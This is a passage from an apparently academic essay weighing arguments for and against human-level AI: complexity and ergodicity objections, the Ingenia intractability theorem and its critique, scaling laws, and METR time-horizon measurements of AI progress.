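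He may be right that they want nothing, but they could do harm without malice. A heat-seeking missile has no desires, yet it corrects its course whenever its target tries to escape. If a machine chose its actions in the same way across a wide range of situations, and chose them better than people do, it would be equally hard to stop whether or not it had a mind. The argument about risk is therefore compatible with everything Searle, Block and Seth say about understanding and experience, unless some human ability requires consciousness.

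Seth mentions that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. Psychologists have found apparent examples in people. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that when a tone ended shortly before a puff of air to the eye, only people who had become aware of the connection learned to blink in time. But a program with a few bytes of memory can learn to do the same, so the link between an ability and awareness in people doesn't show that a machine would need awareness to have that ability.

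## Mathematical arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

A critic can accept that the brain is a physical system, and even that thinking is computation, and still believe that nobody will build a machine to match it. A program that does everything a person does might exist, but people might have no practical way of finding it, as with the combination of a locked safe. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, if they worked, would show that no such program exists. The arguments in this section are compatible with its existence and are objections to premise 3, in particular to the claim that human level is within reach.

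The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can model the mind well enough, because minds and their surroundings change in ways that no model captures. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argue that machine learning would need an astronomical amount of computation to find the right program. Children are a problem for both arguments, because they reach human level in under twenty years on a limited amount of experience.

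### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made their case in a 2022 book, revised it in 2025, and restated it with answers to objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They distinguish logic systems, such as a pendulum, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations, from complex systems, such as an organism. An organism exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts act on each other, its behaviour depends on context, and it evolves, so the variables that describe it now may not be enough later. Conversations are similar, since each remark can change what the speakers want to say next.

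Their argument runs as follows.

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence. They argue that faster chips would not help, because people lack a model of the mind. They allow that people can model parts of a complex system, and give language models, which mostly get grammar right, as an example. But they think the mind needs the whole system to work, since a drug that disturbs only some of the brain's processes can upset a person's thinking in general.

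### Averages over time and averages over people

The formal support for the claim about models is the idea of ergodicity. If one person rolls a die for a very long time, the average of the rolls approaches 3.5. If everyone in a stadium rolls a die once, the average is also about 3.5. A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single run always equals the average over all possible runs. If *X*(*t*) is the quantity at time *t* and E[*X*] is its average over all possible runs, then

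(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows without limit.

In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that a system's average over time equals its average over all possible states if its statistics don't change over time and it has no separate regions in which it can get stuck. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium, where every molecule is equally likely, over time, to be anywhere in the bottle. If someone shakes or heats the bottle, the molecules no longer behave ergodically.

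They take a simple non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But in a long run a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical multiplier per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, depending on the tosses. The average of these is $110.25, although three of the four results are losses.

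| Rounds played | Average wealth | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After a hundred rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead. A few very large fortunes raise the average far above what almost every player has.

### From changing data to the limits of learning

Machine learning lowers the average loss on a set of training examples:

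training loss = (1/*n*) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example *n*)

Engineers care about a machine's expected loss in use, which statistical learning theory connects to its training loss. If the training examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution, and there are enough examples for the size of the model, a low training loss is good evidence of a low loss in use. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use always differs from the distribution in training. For instance, a program that learned to price houses from 2019 sales might not price them well in 2021. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

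The program may still succeed without a guarantee. The step from non-ergodicity to a changing distribution is also doubtful. Suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and half have two tails, and someone draws one and tosses it forever. The share of heads over time is either 0 or 1, while the average over all the coins is ½, so the process is not ergodic. But its distribution never changes, and after one toss anyone can predict all the others.

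In Peters's gamble the distribution does change, because the players' fortunes drift further apart. A program that had memorised how much money players have after ten rounds would be useless after a hundred. But the rule that changes their wealth stays the same, so a program given data from a few hundred tosses could learn the rule and then calculate the whole table above.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this reply. They say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that nobody should infer from it that non-ergodic phenomena are regular, that is, contain recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on a lack of regularity, which is a much stronger claim than non-ergodicity and hard to believe about human life as a whole. Gravity, grammar, arithmetic and hunger are much the same from day to day. Laws and fashions change, but mostly in ways that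 a person who knows their past can follow. How much of the knowledge that human tasks require carries over from the past is an empirical question that can't be settled by the definition of ergodicity.

### Their answers to two objections

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from the universal approximation theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can, with enough units, approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as anyone likes. The function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs must not be a polynomial. If every unit squared that sum, adding up any number of units would still give a quadratic. With an S-shaped function, the difference between two units can form a narrow bump, and enough bumps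 side by side can approximate any curve, as the bars of a histogram do. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs on such a region, some network can approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it. They are right, and Deutsch's proof about quantum computers has the same gap. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, while the world is open-ended and may offer no stable function to approximate.

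These further points are weaker. A woman's answer to "How are you?" varies from day to day, but it may still be a stable function of the question and everything that has happened to her. A chatbot's input likewise includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The input from a lifetime of experience is vast but finite.

The other objection relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, which they think modern physics does not support. They add that the simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all of this, which is a good reason not to expect a perfect copy of anyone's brain. But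 Chalmers's argument requires only an approximate copy, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.

They also say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But each person's brain also follows only one course of events, and people predict their environment only roughly. An exact simulation of a good doctor would be as good a doctor as she is if its cameras and hands worked as well as her eyes and hands.

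Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, and they describe their position, nomological monism, as a strict materialism. They also write that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but the claim they defend is that it is not feasible, because nobody could obtain the necessary models.

### Whether the model has to be perfect

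William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, thinks that even this claim goes too far. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". Saying that mathematics cannot model a complex system could mean that no method could ever do so, or only that no method now known can. Landgrebe and Smith's book asserts the stronger claim, but Rapaport finds evidence in it only for the weaker one.

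Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a mathematical impossibility is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another that obtained the prediction about itself and then did the opposite, stopping if it was predicted to run forever and running forever if it was predicted to stop. The prediction would therefore be wrong. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems. They argue that modelling these systems would take a greater advance than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems cited by Landgrebe and Smith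 describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

More importantly, Rapaport argues that AGI may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers fall far short of that, and Rapaport thinks what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that every model leaves things out and that this is useful, because a person who attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Balloonists fly without tracking the atoms in the balloon, and engineers built steam engines without an exact model of them.

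Landgrebe and Smith claim that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Weather models do deviate this way. Small errors in today's measurements double every couple of days, so a forecast for a particular afternoon next month is useless. But the simulated weather next month still has realistic storms and cold fronts. Similarly, a model of a person that deviated in this way would soon say and choose different things than she would, but they might be just as sensible. It would predict that person badly, but an AGI does not have to predict any particular person.

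Their book gives examples of how a machine without an adequate model of language will fail, such as asking a routine question when someone urgently calls for help, or missing a pun. Rapaport says that people under pressure do such things too. Today's chatbots usually recognise an emergency and can explain most puns, so the examples now give the argument little support.

Rapaport agrees that statistical learning alone may fall short, and in 2023 he thought that chatbots did not really understand anything. But he says that concluding from this that AGI is impossible is like concluding that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

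### Why brains escape the limit

By intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith mean the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they say the human brain has. This is a serious problem for their argument, because they agree that the brain is a physical system. The brain also has a finite past, made up of the environments that shaped its genes and the experiences of one life. If a finite past cannot prepare a system for a changing world, brains should fail as well.

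Brains may cope with new situations because the world is regular enough for old lessons to apply, in which case a machine could learn the same lessons. If brains instead rely on some physical process that does not depend on past regularities, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could have such a process, and their mathematics doesn't show this. Rapaport asks whether they think people have a mysterious, vitalistic ability that machines cannot have.

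They could reply that a brain does not need a model of itself, just as a river flows downhill without solving equations, whereas a computer can do only what its program specifies. The distinction is fair, but if the argument rests on it, the difficulty shifts from the changing world to obtaining a program that copes with change without a theory of how brains do it. Machine learning is a way to obtain programs without such a theory. For example, nobody wrote down the rules by which image-recognition networks distinguish a cat from a dog.

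Landgrebe and Smith doubt that learned programs will get that far. They expect machines to fail on sequences of words absent from their training data, and they think the practical skills people use without awareness can never yield suitable training data. But almost every long sentence is absent from the training data, and language models handle most of them well, so a fair test needs tasks that are new in some deeper way. A robot can also generate its own data on practical skills by trying a movement and falling over, as a toddler does.

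If Rapaport is right, Landgrebe and Smith have still given a good reason for caution about learned systems. A system that does well in training may fail when conditions change, so engineers who want reliable machines will have to keep testing and retraining them. That is an obstacle to AGI, but people who work in changing conditions also make mistakes and have to keep learning.

### The problem that Dr. Ingenia has to solve

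van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, avoid many of these difficulties by granting their opponents nearly everything. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a machine to behave like a person, and they assume that

- thinking is computation, so at least one program with human behaviour exists;
- she can collect perfect data about what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias;
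- she can use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet;
- she needs to do only slightly better than chance.

Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and each behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia draws samples, each of them a situation paired with a behaviour, from a distribution *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning:

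*Given:* a whole number *K* and a way of sampling from *D*.

*Task:* find a program, of length at most *K*, for an algorithm *A* that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance that a random guess is human-like. *K* is the memory available for the program, δ(*n*) is the probability that the training works, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the result must beat guessing. The standard is low because δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can both be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Suppose there are 1,024 behaviours and 256 of them are human-like in each situation, so a random guess succeeds 25 percent of the time. If *n* is 100 and ε(*n*) is 1/*n*², the machine only has to succeed 25.01 percent of the time.

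Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and intractable if no method does. If a method takes *n*³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2^*n* steps, the same problem takes about 1.3 × 10^30, which would keep a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second busy for 40,000 years. A problem of size 101 would take twice as long.

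The paper's main result, the Ingenia theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, or more precisely NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast general method for solving an NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Most computer scientists believe that none does, and the theorem's critics do not object to that assumption.

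### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples, each consisting of a string *x* of *n* binary digits and a label *y* that is 0 or 1, along with a whole number *k*. She also promises that one of two cases holds:

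1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the label from the string every time.
2. No program of length at most *k* predicts the label with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case it is. The extra term in the second case is negligible when *n* is large. With *c* = ½ and *n* = 10,000, it is 1/2^100, or about 10^-30.

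It is hard to tell a perfect pattern from no pattern, because a short program can produce labels that look random, just as a good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key. There are about 2^*k* programs of length *k* to search through, and failing to find one that works is not good evidence that none exists. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction.

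1. Suppose that some learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviours, so a guess succeeds half the time.
3. Run *M* on the samples to get an algorithm *A*.
4. Test *A* on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best algorithm.
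6. If the best algorithm does noticeably better than half, answer that there is a perfect program. Otherwise answer that there is none.

If a perfect program exists, *M* has some chance on each run of finding an algorithm that beats guessing, so repeated runs make success almost certain. For example, if *M* succeeds only one time in a hundred, the probability that it fails a thousand times in a row is about 0.00004. If no perfect program exists, no algorithm that *M* returns can be right noticeably more than half the time. One could appear to do better in testing by luck, but testing on enough fresh samples makes this very unlikely. In both cases the procedure is fast and its answer is almost certainly correct. *M* would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out.

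### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that machine learning is extremely unlikely to produce anything like a human mind in the next few decades. They regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. They think the systems companies now sell are "decoys" that look human-like in casual use but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because these are open-ended too. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a quick way of making the pieces and fitting them together would be a quick way of making the whole.

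They do not conclude that AGI is impossible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

The theorem is about behaving like a person, whereas AGI needs to perform as well as one. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may choose moves that no grandmaster would. Engineers can also use information beyond samples of human behaviour, such as automatic checks on whether a proof is valid or a program runs.

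The theorem's low standard makes it strong, but also hard to apply to existing systems. Suppose that a behaviour is a written reply of a hundred characters. Almost every string of that length is gibberish, so a random guess is practically never a reply that a person might give. A chatbot that gives such a reply one time in ten beats guessing by nearly ten percentage points, far more than 1/*n*² for a situation of any realistic length. Yet van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to meet the standard. They could say that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow longer without limit, but then it gives no estimate of the difficulty for situations of the size that people face.

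### The same proof applied to photographs

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a more basic problem, which is that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. Every step still holds if we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with the names of the things in them. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use as a benchmark.

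But machines have learned to do this. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. Its first guess was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. The training took less than a week on two graphics cards. Each image the network processed contained about 1.2 million bits, so small situations cannot explain its success.

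Guerzhoy gives an even simpler case, in which the machine learns to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same substitution would make this task intractable too, though it is obviously easy.

He traces the error to the distribution *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia's problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in human situations. In the proof, *M* has to work on whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains, so *D* can be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A method could succeed on the human distribution and fail on the others, and then step 3 of the proof would not work. If AI-by-Learning does require a method for every distribution, the theorem is correct, but the problem is the general one of learning from examples, despite its name. Computer scientists have known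 since the 1980s that some efficient programs are too hard to learn in that way.

Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method solves every possible case of the problem they studied, but an engineer trying to build human-level AI needs to solve only one.

### Easy cases of hard problems

A problem can be intractable in general and easy in the cases that come up. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Consider

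(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

If A is true, the second bracket requires C to be true, and the third requires B to be false. The first bracket is already satisfied, so the formula has a solution. If these forced moves had led to a contradiction, we would have tried making A false, and if that had failed too, there would have been no solution. Because each bracket has at most two options, ruling out one forces the other, so a computer can solve very large formulas quickly.

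When a bracket has three options, ruling one out still leaves two to choose between, and the choices multiply. In the worst case, the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT in general is NP-hard. The version with two options per bracket, called 2-SAT, is tractable. Someone who says a formula is hard to solve because SAT is NP-hard has left out a step, since the formula may be 2-SAT. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues have left out the same step, because they have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

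Human behaviour is certainly not an arbitrary distribution. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the grammar of some language. Guerzhoy does not claim to have settled whether human behaviour has enough of this structure to be easy to learn.

### Inductive bias

A learning method exploits structure through its inductive bias, its built-in preferences for some answers over others that fit the data equally well. Without such preferences, no method can learn anything about cases it has not seen. Suppose eight objects differ in three yes-or-no features, and a program has seen the correct labels, 0 or 1, for five of them. The other three objects have 2³ = 8 possible sets of labels, all compatible with the five known labels. Whatever the program predicts for these three objects, it will get an average of 1.5 labels right across the eight possibilities,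 which is no better than tossing a coin.

This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But real problems are not a random sample of them. Convolutional networks use the same weights everywhere in an image, so they can apply what they learn about an edge in one corner to an edge in another. This suits photographs, where a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right, but it would not help on images with scrambled pixels.

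Even if a blind search for a human-like program would take far too long, a method with the right inductive bias might find one quickly. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right bias for AGI, and claims only that nobody has proved it impossible.

The theorem rules out a learner that is fast on every distribution, but a child has to learn only the human one. Children are some evidence that this distribution is not one of the hard ones. They learn to talk and behave like the adults around them after hearing a limited amount of speech and watching a limited number of people, so their brains must have inductive biases that suit the task. Evolution took a very long time to produce these biases, and engineers may find it hard to match them, but the human genome is too small to contain an enormous table of answers.

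### Whether the proof can be repaired

To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include distributions that have nothing to do with people, such as strings that break every rule of grammar. They also include behaviours generated by a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly recover from its output.

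Another way to repair the argument would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including those for making ciphers, so some of what they write down is as unpredictable as any output of a computer. For example, if a spy encrypts messages by hand with a secret list of random digits, no machine can learn to predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so a machine that fails to do so could still be at human level. If the data included the spy's list and her working, the learning problem might be easy. Guerzhoy adds that people may only ever carry out algorithms similar to known ones, and the training data could include the code for those.

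Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated the conclusion without addressing the question of arbitrary distributions. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The preprint states that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The journal version, published in June 2026, changes this to "cannot realistically" and makes the claim about reliability across all domains. A footnote in the preprint allows that systems may mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. That would explain the success with ImageNet if the theorem distinguished narrow tasks from general ones, but its statement does not.

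If Guerzhoy is right, the theorem still rules out a learning method that works on every problem with a realistic amount of computing power. Engineers who hope to reach human level must therefore rely on the particular structure of human tasks, and no theorem guarantees that their methods suit it. This is a fair objection to the claim that AGI is bound to arrive as long as companies keep adding data and chips. Van Rooij and colleagues say that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure that provably finds it. That standard is too strict, since people can have good reason to expect success without a proof. But Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

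## The case that continued progress will reach human level

Premise 3 has not been proved or disproved, so both sides have to argue from the progress so far, which is used to support two versions of the premise. The weak version is that any steady improvement eventually reaches human level unless something stops it, as Harris told his TED audience. The strong version is that improvement at the recent rate will reach human level within years.

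The strong form gained supporters in the autumn of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, who thinks some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Even most people who worry about such outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

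### What the weak form assumes

Machines could improve every year and still never match people, for either of two reasons.

The methods AI companies use may run into a barrier. Piston-engined aeroplanes set a speed record of about 755 kilometres an hour in 1939, and fifty years later their record was only about 850, because a propeller works badly when its tips approach the speed of sound. Engineers went faster by switching to jets. Similarly, a barrier to one method of building intelligent machines need not stop progress if another method exists and somebody finds it. If the first two premises are true, the brain shows that some arrangement of matter gets past every barrier below human level, but not that the methods AI companies use will.

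Or the gains may shrink towards a ceiling. Suppose that an expert scores 100 on some test and the best machine scores 50. In one possible future, the machine gains 20 points in the first year, and each later gain is 40 percent of the one before. Its score approaches

50 + 20 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 50 + 20 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 83.3

and never gets there, let alone to 100. In another possible future, the machine gains 20 points in the first year, 20/2 in the second, 20/3 in the third, and so on. These gains shrink too, but their sum has no limit.

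| Year | Each gain is 40 percent of the last | Gains of 20, 20/2, 20/3, … |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 86.7 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 83.3 | 101.9 |

Like the runner who never finishes the mile, the first machine never reaches human level. But after two years, the two futures differ by only two points, which a noisy test might not detect.

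### Scaling laws

The best-known evidence about how fast gains shrink comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to measurements that relate a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, data and compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the training compute. Ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent, whether the model was small or large.

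In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a more useful formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.336 and β = 0.283. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows, so enlarging only the model soon wastes money, as companies were doing at the time. The team trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than a model four times its size trained on about a fifth as much text.

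The table applies the formula to a series of models, each with ten times the weights and ten times the text of the one before. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token.

| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.57 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 11.9% |
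| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 16.6% |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the row above and improves the loss by about half as much as the previous step did. No amount of compute gets the loss below *E*. But *E* mostly reflects how unpredictable text is. Nobody can know whether a stranger's next sentence will be about her dog or her job, and a model doesn't have to know this to match a person. We can't tell from the formula whether a model would reach human level before its loss got close to *E*. *E* is also not well known. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the constants in 2024 and put *E* at about 1.82, which is higher than the loss in the last row.

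### Smooth error and uneven abilities

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near zero and models above a certain size did much better. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the way the tasks are scored often explains the jump.

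Suppose a calculation takes twenty steps and the answer is right only if every step is. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets the answer right with probability *p*^20. When *p* is 80 percent, the model succeeds about 1 percent of the time. If larger models halve the error per step three times in a row, success on the whole calculation rises to 12 percent, then 36, then 60. A test that gave credit for each step would show steady progress.

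A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, not when the model will be able to debug a program or run a laboratory. To predict that, a forecaster also has to know how many steps the task takes, how reliable each step must be, and whether the model can detect its own mistakes.

### What changed after 2022

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe models that learn to predict text and then answer at once. Companies have since added two ways of improving models. One is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. The other is to let the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so that it uses more compute when answering, not just in training. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model to make good use of the extra steps. If a model that gets 95 percent of steps right learns to correct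 half its mistakes, its chance of getting the twenty-step calculation right rises from 36 percent to 60 percent.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his International AI Safety Report co-authors Clare and Prunkl write that by October 2025 every major developer was training its general-purpose models as reasoning models. In less than a year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl stress that these gains came largely without bigger training runs. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

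These gains are good evidence that progress did not have to stop when larger models alone brought smaller returns, but they may be partly a one-off. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten quickly and cheaply. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The post therefore predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

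### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also find ways to get the same result with less compute. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that, by 2019, training a network to the accuracy of the 2012 ImageNet winner took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months makes a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year, on top of the growth in compute itself.

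These savings arrived unevenly. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions to try to account for the total, about 22,000-fold over the period. Most of what they could explain came from the 2017 switch to the transformer, the network design that language models still use, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. The smooth halving time may therefore come from averaging one large discovery with many small ones, and extending it assumes that researchers will make another discovery of that size.

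### METR's time horizons

Test scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100 percent. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

1. They collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. Since January 2026 they have used 228.
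2. They pay professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. They run the model six times on each task.
4. They fit a curve for the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them, since models are typically several times faster. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that an average success rate can hide wide variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was estimated at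 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
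| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first four rows are January 2026 estimates from METR (2026), published before it corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. The same release gives the doubling times that most forecasts depend on. The horizon has doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The old set of tasks had given 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so the choice of tasks alone changed the recent rates by about a fifth.

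Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust the fastest of these rates. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The models of early 2024 were still in that easy range, which probably exaggerates the growth since then. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids this problem. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but still much faster than every seven months.

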